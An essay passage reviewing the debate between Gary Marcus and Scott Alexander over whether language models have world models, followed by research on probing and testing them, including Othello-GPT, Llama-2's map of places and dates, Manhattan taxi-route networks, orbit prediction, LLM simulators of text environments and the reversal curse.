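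GPT-2 failed this test, he argued, because it could not follow simple situations. Given four plates with one cookie on each, it gave the total as 24. It completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Its answers also varied widely between attempts.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the New Yorker that perfectly predicting the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied that people understand many sentences they could not have predicted. He added that when someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, predicting that a number comes next is not the same as inferring what has happened. His reply shows that people can understand without predicting perfectly, but not that a machine could predict perfectly without understanding, since the machine would need some way of working out the right number.

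In August 2020, Marcus and Davis made the same case against GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review. In one of their prompts, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and cannot smell anything wrong with it. GPT-3 had the person drink it and added, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half.

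Marcus and Davis reasoned that anyone who knows grape juice is a drink would not expect it to kill. Word patterns can explain why GPT-3 predicted a death, because phrases like "you can't smell anything" and "so you drink it" often come before one. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more", and so has no model of the world.

The words "nothing more" go beyond the evidence. An error shows that the model did not use the relevant knowledge that time, but it may still have that knowledge. Marcus and Davis reported that GPT-3 got the juice problem right when they rewrote it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They objected that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason to call GPT-3 unreliable, but not to say that it had learned nothing about juice.

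Marcus and Davis (2020) listed all 157 of their tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. A colleague ran the tests because OpenAI had not given them access. He ran most prompts at two settings, one that always returns the most probable text and one that allows some randomness. At the random setting, GPT-3 solved the table problem by taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. A prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, which in the article led to nonsense about a cremation company, got an acceptable answer at the setting without randomness. So GPT-3 succeeded in another run on at least two of the six prompts that the article presented as failures.

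The totals were 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult and thrown out those that AI Dungeon, a game running on a version of GPT-3, answered sensibly.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

By March 2022, Marcus had extended his criticism to the whole strategy of scaling. In Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he objected that Kaplan's scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is different from comprehension. He added that the laws are only observed trends and might end, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had.

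He then suggested that scaling was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited research from DeepMind and Google which had found that increasing a model's size improved its fluency, but improved its truthfulness, reasoning and common sense less.

The essay is more cautious than its title, which sounds like a forecast that progress was about to stop. Marcus qualified his prediction of a stall with "may" and "perhaps". His firmer prediction, which he did not date, was that deep learning would prove to be only a small part of what trustworthy AI needs. In June 2022 he gave a different explanation of the wall in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, calling it "the stuff that isn't scaling". He cited BIG-bench, a large collection of tests by 442 authors, in which some abilities improved with scale and others did not. He later told Communications of the ACM that the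 original essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI.

GPT-4 refuted the idea that progress had stalled in general a year later, and Marcus himself said there was no doubt that it was better than GPT-3. The June version is much harder to refute, because it holds as long as at least one important ability fails to improve.

Marcus recommended neurosymbolic systems, which are hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs. He argued that much human knowledge already exists in symbols, that symbols handle arithmetic and complex reasoning more dependably, and that engineers cannot easily see why a neural network gives the answer it does. His main example was a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Because that program used only symbols, it is better evidence for symbols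 than for hybrids. AlphaGo, the Go program that combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, was a better example of a hybrid. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, had already proposed a hybrid that would reason with explicit models of the world.

### Alexander retests the failures

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in June 2022 with *My Bet*. He had just bet a reader that image generators would soon stop making their current mistakes, and he used Marcus's lists to show that such faults don't last. He tested the latest version of GPT-3 on prompts that GPT-2 or the original GPT-3 had failed.

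| Prompt | Answer in 2020 | Answer in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | 24 cookies | 4 cookies |
| Someone who grew up in Mykonos speaks fluent... | Creole | Greek |
| Someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home | The keys are in a tower in England | The keys are in a purse |
| A little grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste |
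| A table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table |
| A lawyer has a stained suit and a clean bathing suit | Wear the bathing suit to court | Wear it, though this is not normally appropriate |

By Alexander's count, the new version got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 failures right, and four and a half of the six GPT-3 failures. OpenAI may have improved these results by correcting the published examples by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) had raised this suspicion in March, after a question about Donald Trump's tweets stopped producing invented correlations and began to get the same sensible answer every time. Alexander therefore tried similar examples of his own alongside Marcus's, and found no sign of hand-correction.

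He blamed some of the remaining errors on the prompts. For example, "My keys are now" sounds like part of a story in which the keys have moved. When he asked directly where the keys were, GPT-3 answered that they were on the table in the bar. The model could work out the answer, but a small change in wording made it fail, a sign that its understanding was not robust.

Alexander argued that a failure is poor evidence of a permanent barrier if the next model corrects it within a year or two. He did not claim that this proved Marcus wrong, since engineers could fix the faults of ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, one at a time without making it intelligent. His evidence that size caused the improvement was weaker. OpenAI had also trained the 2022 version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, with human feedback, so his retest could not separate the effect of size from the effect of feedback.

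### Fixing examples and fixing causes

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreeing that a correct answer to any given question had become more likely. He attributed this to more data about how people use words, and saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, the lack of a world model, had gone away. He also reported a new failure. When the prompt stated that Sally's cow died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again, GPT-3 produced step-by-step reasoning that led to an answer of nine months. Davis reported in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* that some answers to his cow prompts were acceptable and the rest were clearly wrong.

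Davis noticed that Alexander, by retesting only failures, could find improvement but not decline. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore reran the whole set at one setting. GPT-3 succeeded on 40 of 80 prompts (50%), compared with 45% in 2020. Bizarre answers were rarer and errors were subtler, but some answers had become worse. Given six frogs on a log, of which two leave and three more join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

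The rerun weakens Alexander's case less than it seems to from the percentages. With so few tests, the margin of error on the five-point gain is about 13 points either way, so the true change could have been a decline or a large improvement. The grading was also strict. One answer advised a diner with no spoon to ask the waiter for one, but failed because it then suggested a fork or a straw as an alternative. Marcus and Davis had themselves warned researchers in 2020 not to measure progress with these prompts.

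### Do people have world models?

In a second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander argued against inferring from a model's errors that it has no world model. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion, and the larger model reasoned better. He put the human brain at about 100 trillion, a comparison he called irresponsible. He did not see how the faults of two much smaller systems could show that a brain-sized one would fail.

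Alexander also argued that people have world models only approximately. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He also cited the Soviet psychologist Luria, who told Uzbek peasants that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, one peasant would not say, having seen only black bears. Alexander thought that people build logical reasoning out of simpler pattern-matching, with the help of age, effort and education, and that a large enough network might do the same. He gave this about even odds.

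The peasant may have refused to vouch for something unseen, so the child is the better example. She has some grasp of the world and still makes silly mistakes. GPT-3's silly mistakes therefore do not prove that it lacked a world model, though the comparison does not show that it had one. Marcus answered that human weaknesses are the wrong standard, because nobody would call a machine AGI for making human-like errors in arithmetic.

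Alexander ended with five forecasts, and Marcus responded to each.

| Forecast | Alexander | Marcus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model appears that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | Agreed |
| Before 2030, one makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Found the terms too vague |
| The first AGI descends from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Found "descendant" too loose |
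| It does so without a shift to deliberately added neurosymbolic methods | 66% | 20% |
| It does so without any paradigm shift | 40% | 10% |

Marcus accepted the last two as bets. He also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters.

### The errors that followed

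Marcus had offered another bet, that he and Davis would need only a day with GPT-4 to find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander turned it down because he expected the same. New errors alone therefore could not settle the argument, but the two views imply different kinds of error. If the models only matched word patterns, a fix would correct the published example but not close variants, and equally simple failures would remain easy to find. A general improvement in reasoning would also correct the variants, and critics would need harder problems to find failures. Marcus made this difference less clear by conceding that it might take three paragraphs instead of one to break GPT-4.

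The psychologist Steven Pinker, who had worked with Marcus on Marcus's dissertation, doubted in *Will future deep learning models...* (2022) that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. He added that even if each did, this would not show that AGI was near.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post correctly. Commenters objected that the prompts were on the web by then and had probably been in the training data. One person replied that GPT-4 had done just as well on a couple of reworded examples. Another doubted that memorising those pages would have helped, since they quoted GPT-3's bad answers. But Alexander's post also included the newer version's correct answers, so GPT-4 may have memorised some of them.

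GPT-4 still made simple mistakes. *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (xcorr, 2023) tested it on a situation almost identical to one Marcus and Davis had used in 2020, in which someone has soup but only a fork. GPT-4 sensibly suggested borrowing a spoon, but also suggested scooping up the soup with the fork. In another test, GPT-4 had to pick the object least like the other two in each of a thousand sets of three. It agreed with most people 63% of the time, where guessing would give 33% and the best possible score was about 92%. From an anchor, a banana peel and a recorder, it picked the anchor, overlooking that only the peel is organic. These questions have no objectively correct answer, so the score measures how closely GPT-4's choices match people's.

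In January 2025, Marcus and Davis agreed that newer models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes, but said they had found others (quoted in Mind Matters' *Common sense is still out of reach for chatbots*). An OpenAI model's answers implied that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth, and confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. The following month, Benjamin Todd argued in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* that Marcus's list of failures was again out of date.

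Alexander had the stronger case on the listed failures. The fixes seem to have carried over to similar prompts, and the critics moved from questions about counting cookies to questions about lines of sight on the moon. Marcus was right that models would keep making errors about space, time and cause, as they did until at least early 2025. But those subjects are so broad that almost any imperfect system will make some mistakes in them. One LessWrong commenter suggested a fairer test of his view, which was to build a benchmark from a class of problems expected to stay hard for LLMs and see whether successive models keep failing it.

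GPT-4 could not show what size alone had achieved because, as Marcus complained, OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, architecture or training data. His bet had been about a model with basically the same architecture as GPT-3 and more data.

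## 2022 to 2026: looking for world models inside language models

Marcus and Davis had used GPT-3's answers to judge what it lacked internally. From 2022, researchers looked for world models more directly. Many trained small networks on games, street directions or planetary orbits, where they knew the full state of the world at every step and could check the network against it.

### Probes and interventions

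As a network processes a sequence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier or regression model that researchers train on these activations to predict a fact about the world, such as whether a square on a board is empty. If the probe also works on activations it was not trained on, the activations contain information about that fact. A linear probe only multiplies the activations by weights and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it can find information that a linear probe misses.

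A powerful probe may itself compute the fact from traces of the input. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on a network with random weights, which has such traces but has learned nothing. A harder problem is that a network may contain information it does not use.

Interventions test whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers keep the input the same but change the activations partway through the calculation, so that they represent a different state of the world. If the output changes to fit the new state, the network was using that information. An intervention is therefore stronger evidence than a probe, which only shows that the information is there.

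### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs change colour. Discs can change colour many times, so working out which moves are legal requires following the whole game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in lists of moves such as "C4" and "H6". They gave it no rules or picture of the board, and did not tell it that C4 lies next to B4. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty.

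| Network | Top prediction is an illegal move | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, nonlinear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Memorising whole games cannot explain the low error rates. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a new network on the rest. On games the network had never seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

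The nonlinear probe read the board well from the trained networks and badly from the untrained one. To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers edited it. In one case they changed the disc on E6 from white to black, by adjusting the activations x in small steps:

x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x

- L measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board.
- ∂L/∂x is the rate at which L changes as the activations change.
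- α is the size of the step.

The researchers edited the network's activations using gradient descent, the method normally used to train its weights. They repeated the edit in each later layer because the network could otherwise restore the old colour using information from earlier moves.

They ran 1,000 such tests. In each, they compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors any illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Errors averaged 2.68 per test without the edit and 0.12 with it. Another 1,000 tests used boards that no legal game can reach, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained those boards, so the network must have been computing legal moves from its representation of the board.

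The linear probes' poor results turned out to depend on how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear probe could then recover the board state, so researchers can evidently miss a representation by probing for it with the wrong labels.

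In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples. The features were very similar across models.

So training a network to predict the next token can produce a world model that the network uses. But Othello has only 64 squares and a few fixed rules, and Othello-GPT trained only on Othello games. An LLM has to learn about a much larger world from text that describes some parts of it often and others hardly at all.

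### Maps and dates in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world in Meta's Llama-2 family of LLMs. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They also trained probes to predict the coordinates of places in the United States and New York, and the dates of people, works and news stories. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe's predictions explain.

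| What the probe predicts | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location of places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year in which a historical figure died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Publication date of a news headline | 0.56 | 0.75 |

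The larger model did better in every row, which gives some support to the expectation that scaling improves world models. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

The model might have stored only which country each place is in, leaving the probe to learn where the countries are. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training. They scored each prediction by the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct spot. Random guessing would score 0.5, and lower is better. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the score worsened from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned geography itself.

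They also intervened on a single neuron whose activity tracked release dates. When they gave the smallest Llama-2 model the title and creator of a work, followed by "was written in 19", setting the neuron to different values changed the decade the model predicted. However, adding random words before a name made the probes noticeably less accurate, so the representations depend partly on context.

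Llama-2 learned from text alone, so the result bears on Bender and Koller's octopus argument. Text evidently carries a lot of information about where things are, partly because some of it states coordinates. But a world model, as defined earlier, also predicts how a state changes after an action, so a map is only part of one. Gurnee and Tegmark claimed only that Llama-2 had the "basic ingredients" of a world model, and said they had not shown that a fuller causal model was built on them.

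### The streets of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues doubted that the usual tests were strict enough in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Their example was a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random every time, without tracking the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

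Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote taxi journeys as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One transformer trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random journeys.

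All three networks seemed to do well at first. For pairs of places that had not appeared together in training, between 96% and 99% of their routes were possible, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly every direction they predicted was legal, and a probe of the activations could usually identify which intersection the taxi had reached.

Vafa and colleagues then introduced two stricter measures. The first, sequence compression, applies when two routes lead to the same corner. If two taxis leave the same place for the same hotel, and one drives east and then north while the other drives north and then east, they reach the same corner. The same directions are now possible for both, so a model with a sound map should allow the same continuations for both. The second measure, sequence distinction, applies when the taxis reach different corners. If the first taxi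 can turn west but the second cannot, the model should allow "west" only for the first. For some pairs of corners, the possible directions differ only several turns later, so the tests use continuations of more than one direction.

The researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave every direction in it a probability above 1%. They scored the measures as follows:

- Compression is the share of cases in which they found no continuation that the model allowed after one route and ruled out after the other.
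- Distinction recall takes the shortest continuations that are possible from one corner but not the other, and gives the share that the model also treats differently.
- Distinction precision takes the differences that the model makes between two corners, and gives the share that are real.

| Training routes | Next direction is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
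| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| (A perfect map) | 100% | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The recall score may understate what the first two networks learned. They were trained to take short routes, so they may give a legal but pointless turn a probability below 1% even if their map includes it. This explanation does not apply to the network trained on random journeys, which still failed half of the compression tests. It passed all of them when the researchers looked only one direction ahead.

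Next, the researchers drew the map that the networks' directions implied. Their program followed each route on the real map and added an imaginary street only when a direction was impossible, choosing the street that let the route continue longest. Even the map for the network trained on random journeys had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. Random errors could not account for this, because when the researchers added them to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the program drew a map much closer to the real one.

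Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen direction with another legal one. The table shows how often the complete route was still possible.

| Chance of a detour at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on shortest routes with traffic | Trained on random routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
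| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The networks trained on efficient routes failed when detours led to situations that efficient drivers rarely encounter. Marcus's number-copying networks had a similar weakness in the 1990s. The network trained on random journeys handled far more detours even though its map was also impossible, so some errors in a map evidently do little harm to navigation.

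Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 or more on all three measures, and it finished 99% of games legally even when the researchers randomly replaced half of its moves. The championship version scored 0.00 for compression, and replacing 1% of its moves reduced its share of legal games from 100% to 66%. The two versions have the same design, so the difference came from the training data. The random games were more varied and far more numerous, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

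They also gave LLMs puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. They then gave it two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether a further clue was consistent with each set. GPT-4 treated the two sets the same way only 21% of the time, so it had solved the puzzles without consistently tracking which arrangements were still possible.

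### Predicting more than one step ahead

One possible cause of the poor compression scores is that standard training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. If two routes reach the same place by different last turns, this training doesn't directly encourage the model to represent them the same way. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, studied models trained to predict several tokens at once. They measured the similarity between activations for different routes that shared a destination and were about to reach the same place, where a score of 1 means the activations point in the same direction. On street networks, the average similarity rose from 0.22 with standard training to 0.32 when the model predicted four tokens ahead.

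This training can also strengthen links that are absent from the training data. Zhong and colleagues showed this with a tiny model and two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. When the model had to predict two steps ahead as well as one, its link from A to D became stronger, although no training example went from A to D. In a city, that link would be a street that does not exist. The link grew stronger because C and D both lead to E, so learning that A ends up at E strengthened the links from A to both of them.

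Their remedy adds a training penalty when the model's prediction of a future internal state differs from the state it later reaches. This raised the similarity on street networks to 0.38. They also report more legal routes and better handling of disruptions on the Manhattan taxi data. The improvement is partial, and it comes from changing the training method, not from making the model larger.

### Orbits without Newton

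In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The formula also applies to problems other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits makes the same step from Kepler to Newton.

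The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. They reasoned that a network's guesses from a few examples depend on what it has already learned, so a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need very few. They call this test an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, which examines what a network's activations contain, it examines how the network learns a new task.

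After seeing 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For five samples of the network's predictions, the program returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

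The five strange formulas are weak evidence that the network follows five different laws, since a search for a formula that fits bad predictions may return a different one each time. They do show that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law. The comparison with the simple method was also somewhat unfair. A planet's mass barely affects its orbit in these simulations, so the network could not easily infer the mass from the positions. The researchers reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and again recovered a wrong formula. In the test on our own solar system, they had rescaled the forces so that mass did not matter, and the network still failed.

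Kepler could predict orbits without a theory of gravity, and so could the network. The study shows that accurate prediction did not lead the network to this more general theory, which nothing in its training required. It does not rule out that the network had a model of orbits.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three LLMs: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to predict the rest. Most predictions were poor. All three models had trained on a lot of physics text, so the weakness was in recognising when to use the law of gravity. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models date from 2025.

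In the same study, researchers took a network that predicted legal Othello moves and trained it to output the complete board. It often got squares wrong, but the board it gave frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to predict legal moves. When networks had to learn new facts about the board from 100 examples, a transformer already trained on Othello did no better than one without that training. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had shown that such a network uses its internal representation of the board to choose moves, but it may not readily be able to use that representation for other tasks.

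### Marcus's essay of 2025

In a June 2025 essay, *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, Marcus argued that LLMs make many of their errors because they are designed to work without world models, which traditional software depends on. By a world model he meant a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of things in some part of the world, though he accepted that it can be incomplete or partly wrong.

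Chess was one of his main examples. The rules and records of enormous numbers of games are all over the internet, and an LLM can recite the rules correctly. Yet LLMs made illegal moves. An ordinary chess program avoids this because it stores the position of every piece and updates it after each move. That same month, ChatGPT lost to the chess program of an Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s, after repeatedly losing track of the pieces.

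These failures are good evidence that the models did not track the board reliably, but weaker evidence that training on text prevents a model from learning to do so. Li, Hopkins and colleagues describe earlier work in which a network trained only on lists of chess moves learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. Chess is a small part of an LLM's training, so the difference may come from how much chess each model was trained on.

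Marcus's definition is also too loose to settle whether language models have world models. It doesn't specify how stable or accurate the representation must be, so an illegal move could mean that the model has no representation of the board, has a faulty one or didn't use it. Othello-GPT's representation of the board seems to meet the definition, since it lasts through the game and changes with each move. Other researchers also disagree about what the term means. Zidan and colleagues report that in reinforcement learning a world model is often just a learned rule for predicting the next state and reward, while elsewhere in AI people expect a general simulator that supports reasoning about causes and about what might have happened. LeCun, who left Meta to build a different kind of world model, uses a demanding definition.

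Vafa and colleagues' formal definition in the taxi study is too strict. A model counts as having recovered a world only if it allows every possible sequence and no impossible ones, so a single wrong turn disqualifies it. Their compression and distinction scores are more useful because they can show partial success. The word "robust" in Marcus's title also suggests a matter of degree, which researchers can test by measuring how far they can change a situation before the model fails.

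### Language models as simulators

A more practical test is to have an LLM simulate an environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs the history of a text-based environment and an agent's next action, and asked them to predict the environment's response and whether the agent had completed its task. The environments were ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (simple science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures), WebShop (an online shop) and StableToolBench (software tools). The table shows how often a prediction matched the real response exactly.

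| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Small Qwen2.5 model, further trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| WebShop | 59% | 57% | 79% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The Qwen2.5 model has only 7 billion parameters, but the researchers had trained it on tens of thousands of records from each environment. Its advantage over a far larger model shows how much relevant training matters. Scores without examples are low partly because an answer with the right meaning in different words counts as wrong. GPT-5's score on SciWorld rose from 13% to 49% when it was given three examples, and it is unlikely to have learned much science from them.

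A simulator's small errors could add up over a long series of actions. To measure this, Li, Wang and colleagues had agents attempt whole tasks in the simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start. With the Qwen2.5 simulator, this ratio averaged 96% in ALFWorld, 91% in SciWorld and 92% in TextWorld. The simulator also continued to perform well in ALFWorld when the researchers changed room layouts or added new types of room, so it had not simply memorised the layouts.

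In WebShop the figure fell to 67%. The simulator could not predict what a search would return, and agents that acted on its invented results went wrong. For agents run by GPT-4o the figure was 56%, and it rose to nearly 100% when the researchers supplied real search results at the start. Some of this failure therefore came from missing information, since a model of how shops work cannot contain a particular shop's current stock.

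The simulators were also weaker when agents behaved differently from those in the training data, which came from GPT-4o. In one SciWorld test, the figure for the less capable GPT-4o-mini was only 49%, apparently because it took odd actions that GPT-4o would not have. The figure rose to 81% when the training data came from four different agents. More varied training data had also helped in the Othello and Manhattan studies.

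Even an imperfect simulator can be useful. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and cannot be undone, so the researchers let agents simulate it first and go ahead only if the simulation predicted success. Allowing up to four such checks raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61% to 65% and that of GPT-4-turbo from 18% to 27%, though more checks did not always help.

### Having a world model to a degree

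These results are compatible if a network can have a partial world model. Asking whether a network has a world model is therefore less useful than asking which parts of a domain it represents, whether it uses those representations, and how well they work in situations unlike its training.

Training a network to predict favors representations that help it predict. A network trained only to name a legal Othello move doesn't need to distinguish between two boards with the same legal moves. A network trained only on efficient taxi routes gains little from learning the streets that efficient drivers avoid. Predicting random games and journeys requires more knowledge of the board or map, and the networks trained on them learned more of it. Llama-2 also fits this pattern, since it represented locations around the world much better than locations in New York, many of which were obscure schools, churches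 and public buildings.

On this view, an LLM probably has good models of some subjects and poor models of others, depending on how much varied text describes them. More data and larger networks should fill some of the gaps, but the studies do not show that they will fill all of them. Several improvements came from different data or training rather than from size.

Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed its moves in the way the rules require, so Marcus and Davis's phrase "nothing more" is wrong as a general description of what prediction teaches a network. The narrower claim that such models often lack robustness has better support, notably from the tests with detours in Manhattan.

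## 2023 to 2026: testing reasoning by changing the problem

The networks that learned taxi routes in Manhattan seemed competent until detours took them to unfamiliar corners. Researchers have tested commercial LLMs in the same way, by taking a problem that a model can solve and changing its names, numbers, word order or size while keeping the logic the same. A model that has learned the underlying rule should do about as well on the new version, while one that relies on remembered answers or on a resemblance to familiar problems should do worse.

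A drop in accuracy can have other causes, though. The change may make the problem ambiguous, add steps, or make the answer too long to write out. People might also do worse on the new version, and researchers can only find out by testing people on both. Most disputes about these experiments are over which explanation is right.

### Reversing a fact

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether LLMs can do this. They invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and trained GPT-3 further on short statements about them. The description always came before the name for 30 celebrities, and the name always came first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3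 model answered correctly after this training.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

On reversed questions, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. This was true for model sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Training on other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders did not help either.

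The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the weakness lies in how training stores facts. Berglund and colleagues suggest a cause that resembles the one Marcus found in his small networks. When a model trains on "A is B", the update to its weights depends only on how well it predicted B after A, not on whether it could produce A after B.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real facts about 1,000 popular celebrities. It could name their parents 79% of the time. Given a parent it had named, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the results with invented celebrities, because OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on and may have trained it not to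 reveal information about private individuals.

Later researchers reduced the problem by changing the training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that a model trained only to name each woman's husband could not name any man's wife. The researchers then added statements to the effect that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. Accuracy on the reversed questions rose to nearly 50%, even though these statements don't identify the husband.

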